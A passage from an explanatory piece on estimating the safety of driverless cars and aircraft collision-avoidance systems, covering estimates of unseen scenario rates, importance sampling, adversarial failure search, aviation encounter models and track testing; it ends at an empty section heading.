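To see why this works, treat encounters with each kind as independent random events. The chance that kind $i$ appears exactly once in $n$ miles is $nf_i e^{-nf_i}$. Add this up over all kinds to get the expected number seen once, $N_1$:

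$$E[N_1] = \sum_i nf_i\, e^{-nf_i} = n\sum_i f_i\, e^{-nf_i} .$$

The sum on the right is the rate at which unseen kinds arise, so $N_1/n$ estimates that rate. For a record of separate observations instead of miles, the corresponding quantity is the chance that the next observation belongs to an unseen kind. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls this the "missing" probability mass.

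In the example with 1,000 kinds, the fleet would see about 368 of them exactly once in 100 million miles. The estimate is then one new kind every 272,000 miles, which is correct, and the developer can make it without knowing how many kinds there are.

Developers can also use the method to distinguish Koopman's two cars long before the end of the test. After 100 million miles, each car has had about 100 surprises. The first has encountered about 37 kinds once and 26 kinds repeatedly. Almost all of the second car's surprises are of different kinds, so its developer can already tell that continuing to drive and fix them will help little.

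For this to work, the log has to keep recording each kind of situation even after engineers have fixed how the car handles it. Otherwise every kind would appear only once and the estimate would be too high. If no kind appears exactly once, the estimate is zero, but that doesn't prove the true rate is zero, just as a record without crashes doesn't prove that crashes can't happen.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the method to fuzzers, which are tools that run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. In tests on six open-source programs, totaling 8.2 months of fuzzing, the estimates had fairly low bias and improved as the fuzzer tried more inputs. The fuzzer chose new inputs partly on the basis of earlier results, so the estimates held up even though the assumption of independent sampling was violated.

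*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses the estimated frequency of new kinds of behaviour as an upper bound on the frequency of errors. The bound holds if testing has revealed no errors, because the first error would then be a new kind of behaviour.

The same reasoning gives a very weak bound for the car. It meets a kind of situation it hasn't met before every 272,000 miles, while human drivers cause a death about every 92 million miles. To match human drivers, the developer would have to show that fewer than 0.3% of these encounters end in a death. The Good-Turing estimate doesn't measure that, or the frequency of any particular unmet kind. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) notes that existing results of this type cover only the total frequency of all unmet kinds.

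*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) calculates how many recorded scenarios a data set needs before it probably includes every category above a chosen frequency. A data set could meet this requirement and still lack thousands of categories just below that frequency.

The results of all these methods depend heavily on how kinds of situation are defined. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) studied programs that recognise a person's activity from motion sensors, and estimated how much of their use falls in states with too few examples to learn from. In one public data set, 14 activities became 44 states when divided by the tilt of the chest sensor, and 78 when also divided by the intensity of movement, with fewer examples of each. With a still finer division, about 95% of use fell in states with fewer than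 five examples.

They again got about 95% for 275 hospital admissions divided by diagnosis, and concluded that the method works across fields. The agreement seems less impressive to me because they chose how finely to divide both data sets, and a fine enough division would bring either figure close to 100%.

For the car, "an officer directing traffic" might be one kind of encounter. If the developer also distinguishes encounters by the light, the officer's clothing and every position of a passing truck, no encounter repeats, and the estimate is that every encounter is new. A useful definition groups encounters that the car handles equally well, but the developer can't know which ones those are without testing them.

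### The curse of rarity

Rare scenarios are also hard to learn from. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, a comment in *Nature Communications*, Liu and Feng (2024) argue that the basic difficulty is the rarity of dangerous events in a very complex environment, whether or not the distribution has a long tail. Most driving data therefore contain very little information about these events.

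At each step in training a neural network, the training program takes a batch of examples, calculates how the network's parameters should change for each one, and averages these changes. Liu and Feng divide the examples into safety-critical ones, which make up a share $10^{-r}$ of the data, and ordinary ones. They assume that the changes for ordinary examples average out to zero, so these examples add noise but no information, and that the noise is the same size in both groups. The second assumption is plausible early in training, when the parameters are still largely random. The variance of the average is then at least $10^r$ times what it would be if the changes for ordinary examples were set to zero.

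If one example in a million is critical, only about one in a thousand batches of 1,000 examples will contain a critical one. Liu and Feng write that existing corrections for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below 1,000 to one, while the ratios in driving often exceed a million to one. The problem gets worse as cars become safer, because they produce fewer critical events to learn from.

They suggest three remedies: collecting or generating more critical examples, building models that generalise better (people learn to drive in under 100 hours), and making critical events rarer, for instance through defensive driving. The first remedy weakens the curse of rarity considerably, since developers don't have to train a car on examples in their natural proportions. But it works only for dangers that the developer has seen or thought of.

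Liu and Feng's assumption that ordinary examples contribute nothing is also questionable. They justify it with their earlier work, in which they trained simulated traffic to behave dangerously around the car under test. Uneventful driving is of little use for training such a model, but every ordinary pedestrian helps when training a car to recognise pedestrians.

### The case for learning from common miles

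Cars don't have a separate skill for every scenario. A car that brakes for a child running out from behind a van uses much the same perception, planning and brakes as it would for a deer. A simple way to express this is

$$p_i = s + u_i ,$$

where $s$ is the chance of failure from causes that operate in every scenario, such as braking late, and $u_i$ is the chance of failure from causes peculiar to scenario $i$, such as misreading a hand signal. Common miles put a very tight bound on $s$. If $u_i$ were zero for the scenario that arises once in 100 million miles, the developer could replace the bound of 63% in the table with 0.001%. The disagreement is therefore about the size of $u_i$.

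Whether a fault is limited to one kind of scenario also affects which tests find it. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* compares a fault that can appear in any scenario with one that appears in a single kind. Developers who spread their tests evenly over 1,000 kinds find the single-kind fault sooner than they would by random driving only if that kind makes up less than a thousandth of the scenarios the car meets. Dividing tests by kind does not in itself help them find a fault that affects all kinds equally.

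Waymo's record gives some support to the idea of shared abilities. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo counts 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404. It counts 7 with pedestrians against 93 for human drivers, and 9 with cyclists against 65. When its cars moved to Atlanta, which has different road layouts and traffic, Waymo found 94% fewer airbag crashes than the human benchmark over 5.4 million miles. A car that had only memorised its test routes would not do this well. These results also supersede Liu and Feng's 2024 description of a significant gap in the safety performance of driverless cars. But cyclists and intersections are common in every city, so the results are much stronger evidence about $s$ than about $u_i$.

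Near misses provide a second source of information. If a scenario produces 100 near misses for every crash, and a crash happens once in 100 million miles, then a near miss happens once in a million miles. In an earlier version of their argument, Liu and Feng (2022) insisted that training data should include dangerous moments in which the car avoided a crash, because training requires examples of success as well as failure.

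Developers can search for such moments automatically. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) applies four measures of surprise to two events that Waymo's cars recorded, another vehicle cutting in and a vehicle braking hard. A useful measure should peak when the other driver does something unexpected. In *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), Koopman, Kane and Black describe how a developer might build a safety argument on near misses, by reporting unusual situations and fixing the problems they reveal before a similar situation causes harm. They add that the developer would also have to deal with unusual situations that arise together, as when a power cut puts officers at dozens of junctions.

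Near misses are least informative about hazards that the car doesn't notice. A car that drives past an officer without detecting anyone records an uneventful trip, unless its sensors pick up the officer jumping aside or another driver braking hard. To estimate a crash rate from near misses, the developer also has to know how many near misses occur per crash, and that ratio may be different for a rare scenario.

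Large fleets let developers see rare events more often. At 4 million miles a week, a fleet meets a once-in-10-million-mile scenario every two and a half weeks, and a once-in-100-million-mile scenario about twice a year. This is a strong reply to the claim that developers will never see such events, but fleet experience is less helpful before release.

As a fleet grows, it also becomes more likely to repeat a failure before engineers can fix it. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100 million miles on average and takes four weeks to fix. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week has a 15% chance of repeating it in that time, and a fleet ten times as large has an 80% chance.

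A car may not need to handle every rare scenario by itself. If it can recognise that something is unfamiliar, it can slow down and ask a person for help, and that one ability would reduce $u_i$ in many scenarios at once. Koopman considers such remote assistance essential, but he warns that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations they have not trained on. The person also has to understand the scene, have enough time and control to act, and make the right decision.

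### Testing whether abilities carry over

A good record in common situations is evidence about a rare scenario if three conditions hold. First, the outcome depends on the same abilities as common driving, without an extra step such as reading a gesture. Second, the scenario doesn't require more of those abilities, as it might if the hazard appeared closer or in worse light. Third, familiar elements don't change meaning when combined, as a stop sign does when a worker is holding it.

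Developers can test whether common driving predicts failures in rare situations by leaving some kinds of rare situation out of the training data, predicting from common driving how often the car will fail in them, and then running direct trials. If they draw 59 kinds at random from a long list and the predictions hold for all of them, they can be 95% confident that such predictions fail for at most 5% of the listed kinds. The result doesn't cover kinds missing from the list.

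For kinds of situation the car has not yet met, the best evidence is probably how it does when it first meets a new kind. In the example with 1,000 kinds, the fleet meets about 632 of them during its first 100 million miles. Suppose the car handles 600 of those 632 first encounters without a repair. Its failure probability in a new kind is then about 5%. Multiplying the Good-Turing estimate of one new kind every 272,000 miles by 5% gives one failure from unmet kinds every 5.4 million miles. The record can therefore be used to estimate both how often scenarios that nobody has listed occur and how likely the car is to fail in them.

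The second figure may be too low. The kinds of situation that appear early are usually the more common ones, and the car may do worse in the kinds that remain. A developer can check for this by comparing how the car did in kinds that first appeared early with how it did in kinds that first appeared late. Someone also has to find the first encounters that went well, which are much easier to overlook than failures.

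Until such tests exist, the assessor must rely on a belief about how far abilities carry over. Zhao and colleagues take this approach when a car receives a major update or moves to a new environment. They treat the failure rates before and after the change as two unknowns and ask the assessor to state partial beliefs about how the two rates are related.

The same approach could also be used for common and rare scenarios, but the result would depend heavily on the belief that safety carries over from one to the other. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that safety in common driving carries over to a certain rare scenario, and gives the car a 50% chance of being safe there if it doesn't. If common miles provide no evidence about whether safety carries over, even an unlimited number of them can't raise the assessor's confidence in the car's safety there above 95%. To be more confident, the assessor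 needs results from the rare scenario itself.

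## Testing on randomly drawn scenarios in simulation

A simulator can put the car's software through a rare scenario thousands of times, varying the details each time. If it draws the details at random, with the same frequencies as in real traffic, the share of runs that end in failure estimates the conditional failure probability.

### From recorded traffic to random cases

One example of a scenario is a cut-in, where another vehicle merges into the lane just ahead of the car. The developer first lists the quantities that vary, such as each vehicle's speed, the gap between them, and how quickly the other vehicle moves sideways. A simulator can run one case for each combination of values. The developer then finds cut-ins in recordings of real traffic, measures these quantities in each, and fits a joint distribution, which gives the probability of each combination.

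The distribution has to be joint because the quantities depend on each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of cut-ins happen at motorway speed and 10% leave a gap of less than five metres, but that almost all the small gaps occur in slow queues. If the developer drew speed and gap separately, 1% of the simulated cases would combine such a small gap with motorway speed. If the real share is 0.01%, the test would contain these most dangerous cases 100 times as often as real traffic does.

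Aviation has used this procedure longest, to test a cockpit device called TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System). TCAS tracks nearby aircraft and, in the last minute before a possible collision, tells the pilots to climb or descend. Engineers have tested it since the 1980s on "encounter models", which are joint distributions of how two aircraft move when they come close (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, used a model built from nine months of American radar data covering more than 24 million flight hours and 393,077 encounters.

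Such a model usually has two parts. The first gives the probability of each starting situation, including the aircraft's altitudes, speeds and headings. The second gives the probability of each change in the next time step, given the current situation. To generate an encounter, a computer draws a starting situation from the first part and uses the second to move the aircraft forward step by step. For aircraft under air traffic control, the model draws both paths together, because a controller who turns one aircraft is often reacting to the other. For aircraft whose pilots simply look out for each other, it draws the two paths separately.

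### What a random draw adds to a list of hard cases

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* defines the quantity to estimate as the probability that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from those it will meet in operation. If the car fails in $k$ of $N$ independent draws, the estimate is $k/N$, and the bounds used for miles also apply to draws. After 3,000 random cut-ins without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the probability of failing in a cut-in is 0.1%, provided the simulator and the distribution are accurate.

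If engineers instead write 3,000 cut-ins by hand and the car passes them all, there is no such bound, because nobody knows how the engineers' choices relate to what happens in traffic. They may have chosen harder cases than usual, in which case the car is probably better than the result suggests, but they may also have repeated the kinds of difficulty they had already fixed. Even a list that included every combination of speed band and gap band would show only which parts of the scenario had been tried, not how often the car fails within each part or how often it will meet that part on the road.

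A developer can test some groups of cases more heavily than others and still estimate the overall failure rate, if it draws cases at random within each group and weights each group's failure rate by the group's real-world frequency. A hand-written list of cases is also a good way to find faults, since one failure is enough to reveal a fault, however rarely it occurs.

The difficulty with plain random sampling is its cost. If the true failure probability is $p$, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of $p$, is

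$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} .$$

If $p$ is one in a million, estimating it with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 million runs, which would contain about 100 failures. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) needed about 26 hours to simulate 2,000 motorway manoeuvres by an autonomous truck. At that speed, one machine would take about 150 years to finish 100 million runs. A thousand machines would take about eight weeks and cost about $1.6 million, at the paper's price of $1.20 per machine per hour. A developer might accept that once, but probably not for every scenario after every software update.

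### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws dangerous cases more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards. Let $x$ stand for all the quantities that describe one case, $f(x)$ for its probability density in real traffic, and $g(x)$ for the density from which the tester draws. Let $I(x)$ be 1 if the car fails and 0 if it does not. The estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\,I(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{f(x)}{g(x)} .$$

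If the tester draws some kind of case a thousand times too often, each failure in it counts as only a thousandth of a failure. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, give the short proof that this is right on average:

$$\int \frac{f(x)}{g(x)}\,I(x)\,g(x)\,dx = \int f(x)\,I(x)\,dx = p .$$

The proof requires $g$ to be above zero wherever the car can fail.

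Now suppose the tester finds a $g$ under which the car fails in one run out of ten, and every failure has the same weight. With a true probability of one in a million, that weight is 0.00001. The only uncertainty left is how many failures occur, and for a 10% standard error the number of runs is

$$N = \frac{1-0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1^2} = 900 .$$

The truck simulator would finish these in about 12 hours.

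Equal weights are the best case. Let $q$ be the chance of failure under $g$, and let $c$ be the standard deviation of the failures' weights divided by their mean. The squared standard error, as a fraction of $p^2$, is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1+c^2}{q}-1\right).$$

With $q$ at 10%, the required number of runs rises from 900 to 9,900 if $c$ is 3, and to about 101,000 if $c$ is 10. The weights become this uneven when $g$ rarely produces some failures that are fairly common in traffic. A few heavily weighted runs then account for most of the estimate, and one more such run can change it a lot.

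Long scenarios make this worse because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of every random decision in it. Suppose the tester changes the odds of each decision by another driver only slightly, so that its weight averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The run's average squared weight then grows by a factor of 1.01 with each decision, reaching 2.7 after 100 decisions and about 21,000 after 1,000. Liu and Feng give this kind of variance as a reason many methods handle only short stretches of driving with few other road users.

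A missed failure region can be worse than uneven weights, because nothing in the results reveals it. Suppose half the failure probability, 0.5 in a million, comes from small gaps on wet roads, but the tester did not know this and chose a $g$ that draws such cases once in a million runs. In 900 runs, there is a 99.9% chance of drawing none, and the estimate will then be about half the true value, with a misleadingly small standard error. In the remaining 0.1% of tests, a single failure with a weight of 0.5 adds 0.5/900 to the estimate, which makes it more than 500 times too high. The estimate is correct on average over many such tests, as the proof shows, but a developer runs only one.

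Testers can easily miss a region because they often choose $g$ using a simpler stand-in for the real software. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that scenarios chosen this way often work poorly on a system that behaves differently from the stand-in. Its method updates the stand-in as results arrive and keeps drawing a fixed share of cases from natural traffic, so that every kind of failure in the distribution will eventually turn up.

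Dietrich and colleagues use the same mixture to limit the weights. If half the draws are natural, no weight can exceed 2. The ideal test then takes about 1,900 runs instead of 900, a modest increase. But natural draws can take a long time to hit the missed region, which has a probability of 0.5 in a million. The 950 natural draws in this test have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting it.

For a guarantee that allows for such regions, Dietrich and colleagues derive an upper bound that holds with probability at least $1-\beta$:

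$$p \le \hat p + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7W\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)} ,$$

where $V$ is the variance of the weighted results and $W$ is the largest possible weight. In a simulated test of adaptive cruise control, this bound tightened almost in proportion to the number of runs, while the usual bound from plain sampling tightened roughly with the square root. For very rare failures, however, the last term is large. With $W$ at 2 and $\beta$ at 5%, it alone stays above one in a million until $N$ reaches 17 million.

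The formula overstates the number of runs needed, but a tester who knows nothing about where failures lie still needs many. By the $3/n$ rule, it takes 3 million natural draws to rule out an unnoticed region that makes up one case in a million. The 900 runs are enough only if the tester already has good reason to believe that $g$ covers all the important ways to fail.

### Training the surrounding traffic

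Choosing $g$ by hand is hard when a scenario has many vehicles that react to each other. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) showed that a tester could change natural traffic at only a few moments and still greatly reduce the required test miles without biasing the result. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) presents a successor method that trains a neural network to pick those moments.

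The network determines when, and with what probability, a vehicle near the car does something dangerous, such as braking hard or cutting in. The rest of the time, all vehicles behave as they do in recorded traffic. Actions drawn from this natural behavior have a weight of exactly 1, so they do not add to the spread of the weights, however long the drive is.

Reinforcement learning trains a network by letting it act and rewarding good outcomes. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed on this kind of problem because of the curse of rarity. Dense reinforcement learning discards the uneventful moments and joins up the rest. In a simpler task, where the network only had to make the car crash, it discarded 99.3% of time steps. For the real task, Feng and colleagues rewarded the network for reducing the variance of the final estimate, so it had no incentive to produce crashes so improbable that they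 hardly affect the estimate.

In the basic experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. It crashed in about 0.16 of every million runs in natural traffic and 3,000 of every million in the trained traffic. Estimating the natural-traffic crash rate with a margin of error of about 30% took 190 million runs in natural traffic and 91,000 in trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. In a simulation of a busy German roundabout, the numbers of runs were 8.9 million and 3,760.

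These figures also show how uneven the weights still were. The 190 million natural runs would contain about 30 crashes, and the 91,000 trained runs about 290. With equal weights, the trained runs would also have needed only about 30 crashes. The uneven weights therefore made the test about ten times longer, which corresponds to a $c$ of about 3.

Feng and colleagues then tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ with the open-source driving software Autoware, on a highway track and an urban track. The car drove on real tarmac while a computer fed it simulated vehicles controlled by the trained network. Across their experiments, they report that the method sped up testing by 1,000 to 100,000 times. They call the method unbiased, meaning that it gives the same crash rate, on average, as their simulation of natural traffic. If real drivers do something that this simulation leaves out, the faster test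 will have the same error in its crash rate.

### Searching for failures

For a developer who wants to repair the car, examples of failure are more useful than a failure rate, especially examples that are likely to happen. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that looks for them directly. A program controls everything random in the simulator and tries to find the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure.

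Lee and colleagues applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. They looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search program ran each encounter from start to finish and used the scores so far to decide what to try next. It gained points for a near collision and otherwise lost points according to how far apart the aircraft stayed. It also lost points for every improbable event. It could therefore improve its score first by bringing the aircraft closer together, and then by finding likelier ways to do so.

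They searched from 100 starting situations, running 2,000 simulated encounters for each, and found a near collision from 18 of the situations. In one, the two aircraft swapped altitudes during the five seconds the simulation allows a pilot to react. The pilot who had been told to climb was by then in the lower aircraft, so obeying the instruction took it towards the other one.

The 18% is the search's success rate. When a later prototype flew about 6 million encounters drawn at random, about 0.017% of them ended in a near collision. A developer also can't get the overall probability of failure by adding up the probabilities of the failures a search finds, because the search returns a few examples and leaves out the similar ones.

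However, a search can show where a new version is worse than an old one. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and the older TCAS side by side from 2,700 starting situations and rewarded the search program when only ACAS X failed. In 27,000 simulated runs, they found 28 such failures. When they instead rewarded failures of TCAS alone, they found 39. Some of the 28 occurred because ACAS X waits longer before alerting the pilots, which reduces unnecessary alarms but leaves less time to react when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast.

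Diffusion-based failure sampling is designed to find varied failures. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network best known from image generators, which learns to turn random noise into new examples resembling its training data. The tester runs a batch of random cases, trains the model on those that came closest to a collision, and uses it to generate the next batch. Each round starts from more dangerous cases than the one before. Because the model learns a whole distribution, it can produce several different kinds of failure.

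Warner and colleagues tried both methods on the software of a commercial autonomous truck. They used one scenario, in which another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck on a highway, and varied only the error in the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. At each time step the simulator shifted the perceived position by a random amount, and the typical size of the shift grew with distance. The two search methods each trained on 1,000 runs before the test.

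| Method | Test runs | Share ending in a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | no collisions |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | 2 cents |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% | 52 cents |

Plain sampling was of some use here. With no collisions in 2,000 runs, the 95% upper bound on the collision probability is 0.15%, given that amount of position error. A standard textbook model of a driver crashed in 40.1% of random runs, so the result clearly separates the truck from that model. Unlike the bound, the searches show how the truck fails.

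Adaptive stress testing needed far less computation, but nearly all its collisions followed one pattern, a problem called mode collapse. It also relied on much less probable errors than the diffusion method did. It first pushed the perceived position to the right, although only the later push to the left was needed for the crash. The diffusion method found more varied collisions, which were about as probable as ordinary random runs. A developer with limited computing resources might use adaptive stress testing to find out whether the truck can fail at all, and the diffusion method to find out what to fix first.

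Warner and colleagues chose a distribution of sensor errors meant to represent the worst that a specification would allow, and did not measure the errors of real sensors. Neither percentage therefore applies to the truck on the road, and a truck with better sensors should do better.

Four of the nine collisions that the diffusion method found were also not the software's fault, because avoiding them would have required harder braking than the truck was capable of. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a search should look only for collisions that a careful and competent driver would have avoided. They trained a search to do this, and 88.7% of the collisions it found met that test, about twice the share of the best earlier method they compared. The share changed to 79.7% and 97.1% when they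 used two other models of the careful driver.

All these searches need a score that rises as a failure comes nearer. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, explain why a good score matters. If a failure needs a starting situation that arises once in 1,000 runs and then a course of events that follows once in 1,000 such starts, plain sampling takes about a million runs to produce it. They use the score to make such starts and such events more likely, and prove that this makes failures more frequent when failures tend to score higher than successes. Distance to the nearest vehicle is a natural basis for the score in cut-ins, but it is less obvious what score would rise as a car comes closer to misreading a police officer's wave.

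### How aviation uses the results

Airliners collide too rarely for engineers to use accident records to design a collision avoidance system such as TCAS. Katz and colleagues put the rate for jet transport at about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, or about one every nine years at today's 75 million hours a year. Engineers therefore compare versions of TCAS on simulated encounters, mainly by the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it.

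Espindle and colleagues ran versions 7.0 and 7.1 of TCAS on 500,000 encounters. When both aircraft had TCAS and both pilots obeyed it, the risk ratio was 1.61% for version 7.0 and 1.59% for version 7.1. If the encounters had been drawn purely at random, only about 24 would have been near collisions with either version, far too few to detect such a small difference, so they used importance sampling. They also compared the two versions encounter by encounter, which gave more convincing evidence than the two ratios. Where the upgrade changed the vertical distance between the aircraft, the distance increased 91% of the time.

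The comparison for ACAS X covered far more encounters. Lee and colleagues report that ACAS X had 20% fewer near collisions than TCAS on a set of 6 million encounters and 17% fewer on another of 75 million. On 100,000 encounters of a type that TCAS handles badly, it had 54% fewer. It also alerted pilots about half as often. Because the size of the improvement depends on which encounters are drawn, their distribution needs as much scrutiny as the software.

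### When the frequencies are wrong

If a developer misjudges how often a scenario occurs, the estimated failure rate for that scenario will be wrong by the same factor. Suppose a car fails in one of every 10,000 simulated encounters with traffic officers, and the developer believes such encounters happen once per 100,000 miles. The estimated rate is then one failure per billion miles. If the encounters really happen once per 10,000 miles, the true rate is one failure per 100 million miles, and running more simulations will not reveal the mistake.

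Errors of this size are plausible when a developer borrows a distribution from another place. The American encounter model has one encounter per 61 flight hours, while European studies found one per 432. Without TCAS, the probability that an encounter ends in a near collision is almost the same in both, at 0.30% and 0.28%. The rate of near collisions per flight hour is therefore about seven times higher in the American model, almost entirely because encounters are more common.

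The risk ratio avoids this problem because the number of encounters per hour appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. Testers could compute a similar ratio for driverless cars by running a model of a human driver through the same cases, but the result would also depend on how good the driver model is.

An error in the mix of encounters affects the risk ratio. In the American model, 60% to 75% of aircraft in encounters are flying level, compared with 35% to 55% in Europe. TCAS has more trouble when the other aircraft is climbing or descending, and Espindle and colleagues give this as one reason it gets better risk ratios in the American model, even though encounters are more frequent in America.

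The distribution of scenarios also includes how the pilots behave. When one of the two pilots ignores the instruction, the risk ratio for version 7.1 rises from 1.59% to 9.61%. If that happened in one encounter out of ten, the overall ratio would be about 2.4%, roughly 50% higher than if both pilots always obeyed. Engineers have to learn how often pilots ignore instructions from records of their responses, because radar tracks from before an alert don't include this information.

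An assumption made for convenience can affect an estimate as much as bad data can. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, wanted the probability that a known fault in TCAS, labelled SA01, would lead to a near collision. With this fault, TCAS is too slow to reverse an instruction that has become wrong. Eurocontrol assumed that the aircraft were equally likely to end up anywhere within a rectangle 223 feet high and 4,860 feet wide. The near-collision zone of 100 by 500 feet fills 4.6% of that area, so Eurocontrol put the probability at 4.6%. MIT Lincoln Laboratory objected in a white paper that the rectangle was badly chosen, and that close encounters in American radar data were not spread evenly.

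Importance sampling lets a developer who corrects the natural density $f$ recalculate the result from the old runs, because $f$ enters the estimate only through the weights. The developer can just as easily try several plausible distributions and report how much the estimate changes. Both work as long as the old runs include enough of the scenarios that the new distribution makes more common.

### Tuning to the test

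Even if the test cases are drawn from the right distribution, the measured failure rate can be too low if the developer used those cases to improve the software. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions on the same 100,000 cases, and each version has a true failure probability of one in 10,000. Each should fail about ten times. If their failures are independent, the version with the fewest failures will fail only about five times, and a developer who picks it will report about half its true failure rate.

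The pressure to do this is strong when developers alternate between testing and tuning. Katz and colleagues describe a 15-month process for ACAS X in which engineers measured its performance in simulation, adjusted it, and measured again. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) notes that evaluations of several ACAS X variants have used the same encounter sets, which are now generally accepted as standards. Using a shared set makes results comparable, but each reuse gives developers another chance to tune the system to that set's peculiarities.

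With random scenarios, the developer can easily draw a new set from the same distribution for the final test and look at the result only once. This is harder with a hand-picked list, because someone would have to think of new, equally difficult cases.

Drawing new scenarios does not help if the software is tuned to errors in the distribution they come from. ACAS X chooses its instructions from a table that engineers optimised for a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots behave. If the test encounters contained the same errors as that model, the system would pass no matter how many engineers drew. Testing on a second model built from other data is a partial check. Espindle and colleagues ran their TCAS versions on a European model and an older American one as well as their own. Real operation is a better check. When pilots flew ACAS X across the United States for nine months, the developers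 still found parts of its alerting and tracking that needed changes.

### Cases that the distribution leaves out

Random sampling can produce only scenarios that its underlying model allows. The encounter model that Espindle and colleagues used contains two aircraft, so sampling from it could not show what happens with three. Lee and colleagues added a third aircraft, and their search program found near collisions from 25 of 100 starting situations. In some of them, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, all three got the same instruction, and they kept flying towards each other at the same height. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem.

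Lee and colleagues had no recorded distribution for three aircraft, so they invented one, with the aircraft evenly spaced on a circle and heading for its centre. That was good enough to find the fault. They would have needed to know how often three aircraft meet, and at what angles, to estimate how often the fault would occur.

Language models offer a new way to find scenarios that engineers have missed. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, give one language model a description of a robot, its surroundings and its safety requirements, and prompt it for difficult scenarios. A second model criticises the scenarios, a simulator runs them, and the results guide the next batch. Hodge and colleagues intend the method partly for hazards that ISO 21448 calls unknown, meaning those the engineers have not yet identified. A model may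 well generate a scenario that an engineer would not, such as a construction worker holding a stop sign. But the scenarios come without frequencies, so they can reveal faults but can't be used directly to estimate the failure rate. To include them in the rate, the developer has to go back to road data, or estimate from the record how often kinds of scenario not yet encountered arise.

Even with a complete description, a developer needs to know when to stop testing. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* argues that this depends on how much risk may remain, but does not say what failure probability per scenario would be acceptable. A developer could try to derive one from human crash rates. Suppose a scenario arises once per 1,000 miles, and the car's death rate from it may be at most 1% of the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The car may then cause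 a death in at most one of about 9 million such encounters, and showing this by plain sampling would take 27 million simulated runs without a death. The developer chooses how to divide the total allowed risk among scenarios, and has to revise the shares when new roads or a different city change how often each scenario occurs.

The 27 million runs are also evidence only if the simulated car fails when the real one would, which developers check against physical tests. The aviation record also suggests that a fault found in simulation can go uncorrected for years. European engineers discovered the SA01 fault through modelling in early 2000, but the proposal to change the software's reversal logic came only in 2004. In the meantime, the fault contributed to a near collision over Japan in January 2001 and to the collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002. The American research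 organisation MITRE found that most of the 12 incidents known by the time of its review were discovered by monitoring real flights for them.

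## Staged tests on tracks and in reconstructed crashes

On a closed track, engineers can have a real car approach a dummy police officer and see whether the car obeys. The car uses its real sensors, computers and brakes, so the result doesn't depend on how well a simulator imitates them. But every run takes people, equipment and time, so a developer can do only a limited number. The developer also has to choose the scenarios in advance, and that choice affects what a pass can prove.

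### Setting up a track test

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* describes how Waymo stages a near-collision. The team first rehearses with one vehicle moving at a time, works out the last point at which the car could still brake, and marks a line that the other participants should not cross. If a scenario is too dangerous for people, the team uses mannequins. Guided soft targets can stand in for other vehicles, but their top and sideways speeds are limited, so they can't reproduce every motorway scenario.

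Waymo records sensor data in many of these sessions. It then replays the recordings in simulation to test new versions of the software, sometimes changing another vehicle's speed or position to make a collision harder to avoid. The drivers on the track can therefore keep a safe distance, even when the simulated vehicles come much closer to colliding.

Regulators and rating bodies use fixed lists of track tests. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, publishes its procedures, and its *Vehicle Assistance* (2026) even specifies a standard dummy vehicle. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) explains that experts base such lists on past crashes. The experts choose a few templates, such as an adult crossing the road, and vary quantities such as speed. Every car model faces the same tests, so buyers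 can compare models, but nobody adapts the list to a particular car's weaknesses.

### What 59 passes prove

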